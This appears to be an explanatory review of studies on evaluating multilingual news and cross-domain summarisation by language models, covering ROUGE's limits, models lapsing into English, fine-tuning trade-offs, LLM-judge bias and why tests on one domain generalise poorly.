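The exception was Sorani Kurdish, where a single-language model with extractive training had the study's highest ROUGE-L score, 43.5. But it was mostly copying, as only 4.6% of the words in its summaries were new, compared with 38.9% in the references. Most of the other models trained on Wikipedia pairs also added few new words. Palen-Michel and Lignos don't report the share of new words for the multilingual mT5 that did best overall, so its lead is weak evidence of skill at abstractive summarisation.

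### Answers in the wrong language

The smaller prompted models often replied in English, although the instructions were to write in the language of the article. Palen-Michel and Lignos measured this with a language identification program. The table gives the average share of English in the output for some of the Voice of America tests.

| Language | Mixtral | Llama 3 (8B) | Aya-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
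| Khmer | 76% | 38% | 0% |
| Georgian | 75% | 45% | 0% |
| Lao | 64% | 49% | 0% |
| Burmese | 59% | 54% | 0% |
| Pashto | 47% | 3% | 0% |
| Somali | 14% | 2% | 0% |
| Haitian Creole | 3% | 0% | 1% |

Some of the English replies were reasonable summaries, while others were apologies or requests for an article the model had already received. Sometimes a model began in the right language and then switched.

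This is probably the study's most reliable finding, because it doesn't depend on the reference summaries or on ROUGE. It also explains part of the low scores, since an English summary shares almost no words with a Khmer reference. Llama 3 had a ROUGE-L score of 8.8 in Khmer. If 38% of its summaries were in English and scored zero, the rest averaged about 14, still less than half of mT5's score.

The larger models mostly used the right language but sometimes added remarks in English, such as a translation or pronunciation guide. Gemma 3 did this most. The team removed these remarks before scoring, so the scores are based on tidier output than a user would have seen.

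### Reasons for the small model's lead

mT5 differed from its rivals in two ways: it was a different model, and it had been trained on the task. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Many-to-Many Summarization with Large Language Models*, separated the two by testing 15 open models both before and after fine-tuning. They also tested three closed models with prompts alone, which makes 18 large models in all, and fine-tuned two older, smaller ones for comparison.

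Their data covers five kinds of text in English, Czech, German, French, Chinese and Ukrainian. They drew it from eight existing datasets, filtered out low-quality pairs and kept suspected contamination below 1% of the test items. In about three-quarters of the items, the article and the summary are in different languages, so the scores reflect translation as well as summarising. The prompts included three sample summaries, which gave the untrained models some idea of the expected style.

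The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for four of the systems. PISCES is the better of the two older models and is about the size of mT5. Vicuna is the 13-billion-parameter version that accepts long texts.

| System | News | Encyclopedia | Dialogue | How-to guides | Technology | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19.8 | 27.9 | 29.5 | 25.1 | 34.2 | 26.0 |
| Vicuna, prompted | 19.0 | 27.2 | 22.6 | 20.3 | 33.0 | 22.9 |
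| PISCES, fine-tuned | 27.2 | 28.2 | 34.1 | 36.3 | 24.3 | 30.8 |
| Vicuna, fine-tuned | 36.9 | 40.4 | 41.2 | 34.5 | 38.3 | 38.0 |

In Wang and colleagues' study, as in Palen-Michel and Lignos's, a small fine-tuned model beat a much larger prompted one overall. But fine-tuning raised Vicuna's score by 15 points, well above PISCES's score. So mT5 probably beat Llama 3.3 more because it was fine-tuned than because of any special strength, and a fine-tuned Llama might have beaten it. Large models also needed less training data. With 2,000 examples, Vicuna scored 25.6 and PISCES 7.2. If this also holds for languages that Wang and colleagues did not test, such as Shona, fine-tuning a large model would be worth trying for them.

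Fine-tuning may raise scores without making summaries more useful. A model trained on Voice of America summaries learns how long they usually are, which facts come first and which stock phrases recur. The Voice of America test references share these features, so part of mT5's lead may come from matching their style.

Length alone can change a ROUGE score substantially. If a reference has 55 words, a 55-word summary that shares 25 of them has a ROUGE-1 score of 50/110, or 0.45. A 150-word summary that shares 30 has a score of 60/205, or 0.29, even though it covers more of the reference. Wang and colleagues found that prompted models tended to write longer summaries than fine-tuned ones, and the news references they used average only about 55 tokens (words or pieces of words).

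GPT-4o did better than PISCES on technology texts, where the references average about 245 tokens. That fits the explanation based on length, but it could also be because PISCES can process only about the first 1,000 tokens of a document, and the technology documents average nearly 2,900.

The Khmer result is just as hard to interpret. mT5's three largest leads are in Khmer, Burmese and Lao, for which it had thousands of Voice of America training examples. In Amharic and Somali, where it had none and learned from BBC summaries instead, it led by only three and five points. Matching the outlet's style could explain this pattern. But two of the smaller models often lapsed into English in Khmer, Burmese and Lao, so the prompted models may simply be worse at those languages. The style explanation also fits Pashto badly, since mT5 had the most training examples in that language but led by only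 six points. Training mT5 on BBC summaries alone and testing it on Voice of America articles in Burmese and Pashto, which both datasets cover, would help separate the two effects.

### The judge that preferred the larger model

M-Prometheus, the LLM judge in the study by Palen-Michel and Lignos, tended to rate Aya Expanse above mT5. It was instructed to give a single mark from 1 to 5 based on accuracy, coverage, fluency and whether the summary was in the language of the article. The judge did not use the reference summary, so models were not penalised for writing in a different style from Voice of America.

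M-Prometheus may have given high scores to good summaries that ROUGE undervalued. It may also have favoured the kind of fluent text that large models produce, whether or not the content was right. It is built on another large model, Qwen 2.5, and its additional training was largely in six languages. Its developers tested it in about 30 languages, most of them well resourced.

Palen-Michel and Lignos lean towards bias as the explanation, because the judge's scores generally did not rise with ROUGE or BERTScore in less-resourced languages, while the measures agreed better in English. However, the same pattern would appear if the judge were right and ROUGE and BERTScore were wrong, which weakens their argument.

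Wang and colleagues found a similar split. They had GPT-4o score 500 summaries per system on a five-point scale. PISCES, which had beaten GPT-4o on ROUGE, received 3.58 for coherence and 4.15 for relevance, while GPT-4o gave its own summaries 4.66 and 4.83. GPT-4o is unlikely to be an impartial judge of its own summaries, although it rated them below those of PISCES for conciseness (3.30 against 3.95).

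Only readers of these languages can settle the matter, but Palen-Michel and Lignos had no human ratings. They write that even a partial human evaluation would have cost thousands of dollars, and promise to release all the summaries so that speakers can assess them. A sensible start would be to show Khmer readers a few hundred articles, each with the summaries by mT5 and Llama 3.3 in random order, and ask which they prefer.

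The study also provides little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Its largest model dates from 2024, and the team compressed some models to save memory, which can reduce quality. The newest model Wang and colleagues tested is also from 2024.

### Factual errors after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues used human evaluators for only one pair of languages. Three graduate students fluent in English and Chinese read 100 English documents and the Chinese summaries that five systems wrote. They looked for four kinds of error: events that cannot be inferred from the document, wrong details, wrong statements of what happened, and wrong names. The table gives the percentage of summaries with each kind of error.

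| System | Unsupported event | Wrong detail | Wrong action | Wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 8 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Llama 2 (13B), prompted | 17 | 13 | 9 | 12 |
| Llama 2 (13B), fine-tuned | 23 | 18 | 7 | 9 |
| Vicuna (13B), prompted | 12 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Vicuna (13B), fine-tuned | 17 | 16 | 10 | 6 |

Fine-tuning raised both open models' ROUGE-1 scores by about 15 points across the whole test set. In the 100-document sample, it also came with more unsupported events and wrong details, though fewer wrong names. GPT-4 made the fewest errors of every kind, despite a much lower ROUGE score than either fine-tuned model. A difference of five or six percentage points could be due to chance in a sample this small, but unsupported events and wrong details rose in both open models.

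Wang and colleagues suspect that the models learned to add information because the human-written summaries in the training data did so. This is plausible, since roughly a third of the XL-Sum references that Hasan and colleagues checked contain information that is not in the article. A model that imitates this habit may have to guess details that a reporter would know, such as a minister's first name.

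mT5 learned from the same kind of reference in the other study, so its Khmer summaries may contain similar errors. ROUGE would not reliably reveal them.

### Translating into English and back

Palen-Michel and Lignos had Gemma 3 and Aya Expanse translate each article into English, summarise the translation in two sentences and translate the summary back. In all 13 languages, the scores were below those of the best model that summarised the articles directly, even though working in English may help a model that is better at English than at, for example, Khmer.

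Some of that difference comes from comparing different models. Adding two rounds of translation lowered Gemma's own ROUGE-L score by about two to five points in 12 languages and raised it slightly in Lao. Aya Expanse lost more, falling from 13.0 to 3.5 in Khmer. Translation gives a model more chances to make mistakes, but it also changes the wording, and ROUGE penalises a good synonym as heavily as a mistake. The drop is therefore good evidence against the method only where it is large.

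*Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (June 2026) tests how well models summarise English news articles in 24 other languages, either directly or with a separate translation step. Ryu, Liu and colleagues built the benchmark, called MEA, from 200 articles with expert-written English summaries. Google's translation system produced the reference summaries in the other languages, and GPT-4o-mini checked them. An LLM judge scored the models' summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The table shows the average of the four scores.

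| Model | 15 well-resourced languages, direct | 6 mid-resourced languages, direct | Burmese, Khmer and Georgian, direct | Burmese, Khmer and Georgian, English summary then translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (2B) | 3.8 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Tiny Aya Global (3B) | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| gpt-oss (20B) | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Writing the summary in English and then translating it helped two of the models in the three least-resourced languages and made almost no difference to the others. Translating the whole article first was riskier and cut Tiny Aya's scores in those languages to about 2, probably because more errors build up in a longer translation.

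A third approach is to fine-tune a translation program so that it summarises as it translates. *Cross Lingual Abstractive Summarization for Marathi* reports that this approach clearly beat two older models, IndicBART and mBART-50. But the summaries are in English, so the result does not measure how well a model writes Marathi.

### The gap to English

Ryu and colleagues conclude that summaries in other languages consistently fall short of English ones, but their detailed results are more mixed. Tiny Aya averaged 4.56 in English, 4.56 in Vietnamese and 4.61 in Portuguese, so by the judge's scores the gap has closed for some languages. For Burmese, Khmer and Georgian, it remains large in three of the four models. It is much smaller for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen, which suggests that better models can narrow the gap, but the benchmark includes no leading closed model.

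Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from the gap. The articles are all in English, so a model can do well without being able to read Khmer. An LLM judge assigns the marks, and it could be too harsh or too lenient if its Khmer is weak.

A lower mark can involve factual errors, as examples from the study show. One article mentions that a football team will play in the Scottish Cup semi-finals. The German summary gets this right, the Hungarian one puts the team in the final, and the Turkish one puts it in the semi-final of a "Champions Cup". Another article is about a man accused of manipulating a Wikipedia biography. When the model translated the article before summarising it, the Korean summary gave the manipulation as the reason for sanctions, though it also reported his denial. The reference describes the manipulation only as an allegation.

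Ryu and colleagues also looked for the source of such errors inside the models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the team estimated which word each layer would have produced. Signs of translating and summarising appeared together in the late layers, as did the wrong facts, so the models apparently do not finish an English summary internally and then translate it. When the team shifted the smallest model's late layers towards their state when summarising in English, its average mark in Korean rose from 3.15 to 3.49. In Georgian, where the need was greatest, it fell from 1.23 to 1.13.

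### AI assistants and the news

Most people use these models through chatbots and search tools, which may behave differently from a model in an experiment. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested AI assistants' answers about news in several countries. Their study, published in October 2025, found significant problems in 45% of the answers and problems with sources in 31%, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Such errors could affect many people, since 10% of respondents to the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of news habits used chatbots for news.

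The 45% figure is for answers to questions about the news, so it is not an error rate for summaries. To answer such a question, an assistant has to work out what the user wants, find sources, decide which to trust, combine them and credit them correctly. A summariser is given the article and only has to condense it. For example, an assistant asked who the mayor of a town is might find an article from before the last election, summarise it perfectly and still give the wrong name. Many problems with sources could not arise if the user had supplied the text.

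The error rate for summaries could therefore be much lower, but the EBU figures can't show how much lower, or whether it differs between languages. Broadcasters could find out by having the assistants summarise articles they have published in each language and asking the journalists who wrote the articles to check the summaries.

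## What a test on one kind of text can show

Most scores for non-English summaries come from tests on news articles. Dahan and Stanovsky surveyed 133 summarisation datasets and found that roughly half use news, with the share rising above 70% for languages other than English. They sort the rest into eight other kinds of text: dialogue, scientific papers, legal documents, encyclopedia entries, opinions, social media, literature and how-to guides. The scientific datasets are mostly in English, while the legal ones cover more languages.

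### Why news is a special case

Reporters put the main facts first, so a program that copies an article's opening sentences can score well without being able to judge what matters. A summariser that can't beat this program, called the lead baseline, has shown little skill. One German summariser scored below the lead baseline until Aumiller and colleagues removed summaries copied from the articles from the test data.

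XL-Sum gives the lead baseline less of an advantage, because it uses the opening paragraph as the reference summary and removes it from the article. But the next few sentences of a news story usually expand on the same facts, so a model still does best by drawing on text near the top.

Unlike news stories, court rulings often don't open with their main point. Suppose a tenant stopped paying rent because the heating had broken. A news story might begin, "Tenants may withhold rent when their heating fails, the supreme court ruled on Friday." The ruling might begin with the names of the parties and the date of the lease, go through the arguments on both sides, and reach its conclusion in paragraph 41, so its first three sentences would leave out the decision.

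*One Law, Many Languages* (2023) reports scores for models that write the short official summaries of leading Swiss court decisions. Some were versions of mT5 fine-tuned on the task. The large version, with input limited to 512 tokens of each ruling, had a ROUGE-1 score of 24.8, while the small version, with a limit of 2,048 tokens, scored 27.9. Including more of the ruling apparently helped more than using a larger model.

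Meetings pose other problems. They may open with apologies for absence, and participants may reverse a decision forty minutes after making it. A summariser has to follow who said what and which proposal the participants finally accepted.

### Conclusions from a single domain

If the reference summaries are sound and the score agrees with readers' opinions, a high score on Hausa news is good evidence that a model can summarise Hausa news. That may be all a company needs to know if it only wants to summarise Hausa news.

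A bad result on one kind of text can be enough to refute a general claim about a model. The claim that a model summarises Khmer well implies that it can summarise Khmer news. In the study by Palen-Michel and Lignos, 38% of Llama 3's output for Khmer news was in English, which refutes the claim for that model without a test on other texts, such as court rulings. A good result on news does not establish the general claim, because the model may still fail on other texts.

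Using one domain also makes comparisons between languages easier to interpret. If a model does worse on Telugu court rulings than on Spanish news, the cause could be the language or the kind of text. Using news in both languages makes the second explanation less likely, although news sites differ and ROUGE scores are hard to compare across languages. The gap between Telugu and Spanish could still be larger or smaller for other kinds of text, such as medical leaflets.

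A test on one domain, such as news, cannot show how the models' scores or ranking would change on other kinds of text, however many news articles it includes.

### Why more news articles don't help

Suppose we want to know a model's average score over all the kinds of text that people summarise in a language. We choose *D* domains at random and *n* texts from each. Some domains are harder than others, and some texts are harder than others in the same domain. The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The differences between domains average out over only *D* domains, while the differences between texts average out over all *Dn* texts. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured average and the true one, is therefore

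standard error = √(between-domain variance ÷ *D* + within-domain variance ÷ *Dn*)

In an invented case, the standard deviation is 5 points between domains and 10 points between texts in the same domain.

| Domains | Texts in all | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | √(25 + 0.01) | 5.0 |
| 2 | 10,000 | √(12.5 + 0.01) | 3.5 |
| 6 | 10,000 | √(4.17 + 0.01) | 2.0 |
| 6 | 150 | √(4.17 + 0.67) | 2.2 |

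In this case, 150 texts from six domains give a much better estimate than 10,000 texts from one.

A researcher with 10,000 news articles would not notice the problem. Estimating how much domains differ requires at least two domains, so the usual error calculation includes only the differences between articles. It gives 10 ÷ √10,000, or 0.1, which is correct for the model's average on news but 50 times too small for its average on all kinds of text.

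The formula also assumes that researchers choose domains at random, but they often choose texts that are easy to collect. If news is easier to summarise than most other text, news-only scores will overestimate performance on the rest, and the formula does not account for this bias.

Rankings can be more stable than scores. If every model loses eight points on court rulings, their order stays the same. How well a comparison of two models generalises depends on how much the *difference* between their scores varies from one domain to another, and measuring this also takes several domains.

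### Six domains in English and Chinese

*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes MSumBench, a benchmark built for this kind of comparison. It has 25 English texts from each of six domains: news, medical papers, government reports, interviews, meetings and conversations with a booking service. GPT-4o translated the texts into Chinese, another model flagged doubtful sentences, and native Chinese speakers reviewed those sentences.

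The team tested eight models. Three were closed (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and three were large open models (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5). The other two, BART and the version of mT5 trained on XL-Sum, were older and smaller, and BART handles only English.

Different facts matter in different domains. The main arguments matter in an interview, while the price and time matter in a booking. Min and colleagues therefore drew up a separate list of categories for each domain, and GPT-4o used it to extract key facts from every text. Three models then checked the facts. Online workers, three for each item, judged the summaries on three qualities:

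- **faithfulness**, the share of sentences without a factual error;
- **completeness**, the share of key facts that the summary includes;
- **conciseness**, the share of sentences that contain a key fact.

To help the MSumBench workers spot errors, one copy of Llama 3.1 generated a defence of each sentence, a second generated a criticism and a third generated a provisional verdict. In an earlier benchmark, workers had seen only one model's judgement. When two experts rechecked a sample of that benchmark, 95% of the workers' mistakes matched the model's judgement. Workers' accuracy was 80% in the earlier benchmark and 93% in MSumBench.

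The table gives faithfulness as a percentage. The first two columns of figures are averages for the six large models.

| Domain | Large models, English | Large models, Chinese | BART, English | mT5, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings | 94 | 83 | 76 | 2 |
| News | 91 | 86 | 94 | 68 |
| Interviews | 89 | 83 | 86 | 18 |
| Government reports | 88 | 78 | 83 | 32 |
| Medical papers | 82 | 82 | 76 | 18 |
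| Meetings | 77 | 65 | 50 | 14 |

A test on news alone can be badly misleading. BART was only two points behind Claude, the best model, on news, probably because one of the two versions used had been fine-tuned on CNN/Daily Mail, the source of the news texts. It was 30 points behind on meetings. mT5 is even more relevant to languages other than English, since many of them have little training data for summarisation apart from XL-Sum. About two-thirds of its sentences about Chinese news were accurate, but hardly any of its sentences about bookings were.

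For the large models, the English averages have a standard deviation of about six points between domains, close to the five points in the invented case. The models' ranking also changed from one domain to another. Gemini was seventh of the eight models on English news but first on bookings, and Llama was first on government reports but seventh on interviews. Claude never ranked below fourth.

Some of this movement is chance. Each model wrote only about 110 sentences per domain, so two equally able models could easily score several points apart. Gemini's two-point lead over GPT-4o on bookings therefore means little. The drop in BART's and mT5's scores outside news is much too large to be chance.

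The ranking also depends on the quality measured. Averaged over the six domains, Claude was the most faithful model in both languages, Gemini the most complete and Qwen the most concise.

### The language gap depends on the domain

The large models were less faithful in Chinese than in English by five points on news, ten on government reports and bookings, and twelve on meetings. On medical papers there was no gap. A test that used only news would have suggested that switching to Chinese costs about five points, less than half the loss on meetings. (Min and colleagues write that faithfulness rose in Chinese for reports and interviews, but their own figures show a fall in both.)

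The Chinese source texts were translations, so they may not resemble the minutes of a real Chinese meeting. The workers also read the Chinese summaries in English translation, which could hide a model's mistakes or add new ones. The test therefore doesn't measure how well the models write Chinese.

Factual errors came in four types: information from outside the text, wrong names or numbers, wrong relationships between things, and outright contradictions. The mix of types was similar in English and Chinese, and in closed and open models. Min and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a property of language models that does not depend on the language. That goes too far, because errors were more frequent in Chinese even though the mix of types was similar. The study also covers only two languages, both with a great deal of training data, and does not break down the error types by domain.

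### Scores that work on news but not elsewhere

Automatic scores also need testing in more than one domain. AlignScore, a program that checks whether a source text supports a summary, correlated with the workers' faithfulness judgements at 0.73 on English news but only 0.28 on bookings. The large models made few errors on bookings, which may have left less for the program to detect.

ROUGE-1 varied even more. In Chinese, its correlation with completeness was 0.59 on meetings and −0.23 on news. The news figure could be due to chance, but it doesn't support using ROUGE to judge completeness in Chinese news. Someone who had checked ROUGE only on meetings would have trusted it too much on news.

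The study also tested four of the large models as LLM judges. All four agreed less with people about faithfulness in Chinese than in English. Qwen's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.67 in English to 0.59 in Chinese, and Llama's fell from 0.55 to 0.41. Models that summarised well also tended to judge well (correlation 0.71). Claude gave its own summaries higher marks than the other judges did, but Llama gave its own lower marks.

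### German public administration

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark that tests models on the kinds of text German civil servants read. It compares 39 models on four summarisation datasets. Its main score, from 0 to 1, averages four measures: two kinds of similarity to the reference summary, an LLM judge's comparison of the facts in the summary and the reference, and the share of summaries that are actually in German.

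| Dataset | Texts used | Average text length (tokens) | Average summary length (tokens) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union laws (EUR-Lex-Sum) | 850 | 13,689 | 818 | 0.73 |
| Policy documents, summarised by experts | 40 | 2,991 | 333 | 0.71 |
| Swiss court rulings | 1,530 | 1,951 | 75 | 0.69 |
| Ministry publications | 1,530 | 23,092 | 91 | 0.63 |

Model rankings were similar on most pairs of datasets, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.83, but the correlation between the rankings on court rulings and ministry publications was only 0.46. Mistral Small 3.1 ranked first on two datasets and 27th on court rulings. Llama 3.3 ranked between second and fourth on three datasets and 24th on court rulings. An office that chose either model to summarise policy documents could be disappointed if it later used the model on court rulings.

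The cause is uncertain because the datasets differ in more than their subject. Court summaries are very short, and one of the similarity measures penalises long answers. But Llama did well on ministry publications, whose reference summaries are almost as short, so length alone doesn't explain its fall. The specialised form of a Swiss court summary may explain it better. Rewording the prompt can also change rankings. In a separate test of 15 models on European Union laws, it moved some models by up to seven places.

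MÖVE is also a real example of the statistical problem. Dalerci and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval for each model by repeatedly resampling texts from the same four datasets. The intervals are narrow, typically 0.015 wide. By these intervals, Mistral Large 3 is clearly first with a score of 0.780, ahead of the next two models at 0.770.

This is good evidence that Mistral Large 3 would stay ahead on new texts from these four sources, but much weaker evidence about citizens' letters or council minutes, because the calculation keeps the kinds of text fixed. The four averages in the table suggest a standard error of about 0.02 for a model's score on German administrative text in general, whereas the reported intervals imply about 0.004. The difference between two models may vary less across kinds of text than a single model's score does, but Mistral Small's sharp drop on court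 rulings suggests that it can still vary a good deal.

Even a single domain may be too broad a category for one score. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) compares six models on five collections of meetings. By ROUGE-1, Llama 3.1 was best on one collection, Gemma 4 on two and Mistral 7B on the other two. Gemma ranked first overall when each collection had equal weight, but Mistral ranked first when each item did, because one collection contains 862 of the 1,168 items. Reporting a single score for meetings requires choosing between these averages, and the choice can change which model ranks first.

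### One kind of text in 24 languages

EUR-Lex-Sum contains European Union laws and their summaries in the Union's 24 official languages, so the language varies while the kind of text stays the same. According to Dalerci and colleagues, the summaries were first written in English, and professional translators produced the other versions. The test set has 188 laws per language. Because the summaries correspond across languages, a model can be tested on the same content in Estonian and in French, which the BBC articles in XL-Sum don't allow.

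*LexLattice* uses this design to test transfer between languages. It trains its summariser on the 12 languages with more resources, then tests it on the other 12, including Lithuanian, without further training. Such a test can show whether skill at summarising European law carries over to a new language, but not whether it carries over to Lithuanian news or medical records.

The choice of score still affects comparisons between languages. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 25 laws per language. French ranked first and Greek last by ROUGE, but Greek ranked first and Polish last when a neural network compared the meanings of the texts. The paper gives more weight to ROUGE because exact terms matter in law. However, some versions of ROUGE discard letters outside the Latin alphabet, which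 would put Greek at an unfair disadvantage. With so few texts, chance may also have affected the order.

EUR-Lex-Sum covers only official languages of the European Union. Yoruba, Khmer and Quechua have no equivalent collection of laws with professionally translated summaries.

### Do stronger models make the domain matter less?

Much of this evidence comes from old or narrowly trained models, so it may not fully apply to modern ones. BART and mT5 failed on meetings because they had been trained almost entirely on news or short conversations, whereas a modern general-purpose model's training data includes court rulings, minutes and medical papers. Better general training seems to reduce the differences between domains. In MSumBench, the large models' average faithfulness in Chinese ranged from 65% to 86% across domains, compared with 2% to 68% for mT5.

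The newest broad comparison, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), gives the objection some further support. It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 on five kinds of text. Four automatic methods broke each summary into claims and checked them against the source. The table gives the average share of claims that the source supports.

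| Kind of text | Human summaries | Best model | Weakest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union laws, 24 languages | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Chinese web novels | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| English news, several articles per event | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| English videos of scientific talks | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| English news reports on scientific papers | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The five models score within three points of each other on every kind of text. GPT-5.4 came first on four of the five kinds, and Claude came first on European Union laws. A buyer who cared only about this measure would lose little by choosing a lower-scoring model. However, GPT-5.4 also did the checking for all four methods, which may have raised its own score.

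The comparison between models and people depends much more on the kind of text. Human summaries were better supported by their sources than the models' summaries on four kinds of text, but less well supported on science news. Journalists who write about a scientific paper often add background that the paper doesn't contain. When Liu and colleagues had the methods also check claims against web pages, the human score on science news recovered. A test on science news alone, checked only against the sources, would have suggested that models are more accurate than people.

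Human raters also ranked the summaries without knowing their source. They preferred the human summary to a given model's summary between 66% and 90% of the time, and the order of the five models changed from one dataset to another. So when strong models perform similarly, small differences between domains can change which one ranks first.

Document length made a clear difference too. For science news, Liu and colleagues divided the source papers into three groups by length and compared ratings on a five-point scale. People scored higher than the models on informativeness, by 0.18 points for the shortest papers and 0.54 for the longest. News articles are usually much shorter than scientific papers or laws, so a test on news may miss a weakness that appears only in long documents.

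The objection is weakest for languages with little data. Liu and colleagues covered Chinese, English and the official languages of the European Union, and note that they had no data for Arabic, Hindi or Swahili. They ran their tests between March and May 2026, and stronger models released since then may vary less between domains. But a model may have been trained on plenty of Hausa news and very few Hausa contracts or medical leaflets, because fewer of them are online. It may be able to apply what it learned from English contracts, or it may lack the Hausa legal terms. A Hausa test on the scale of MSumBench would need only 150 texts.
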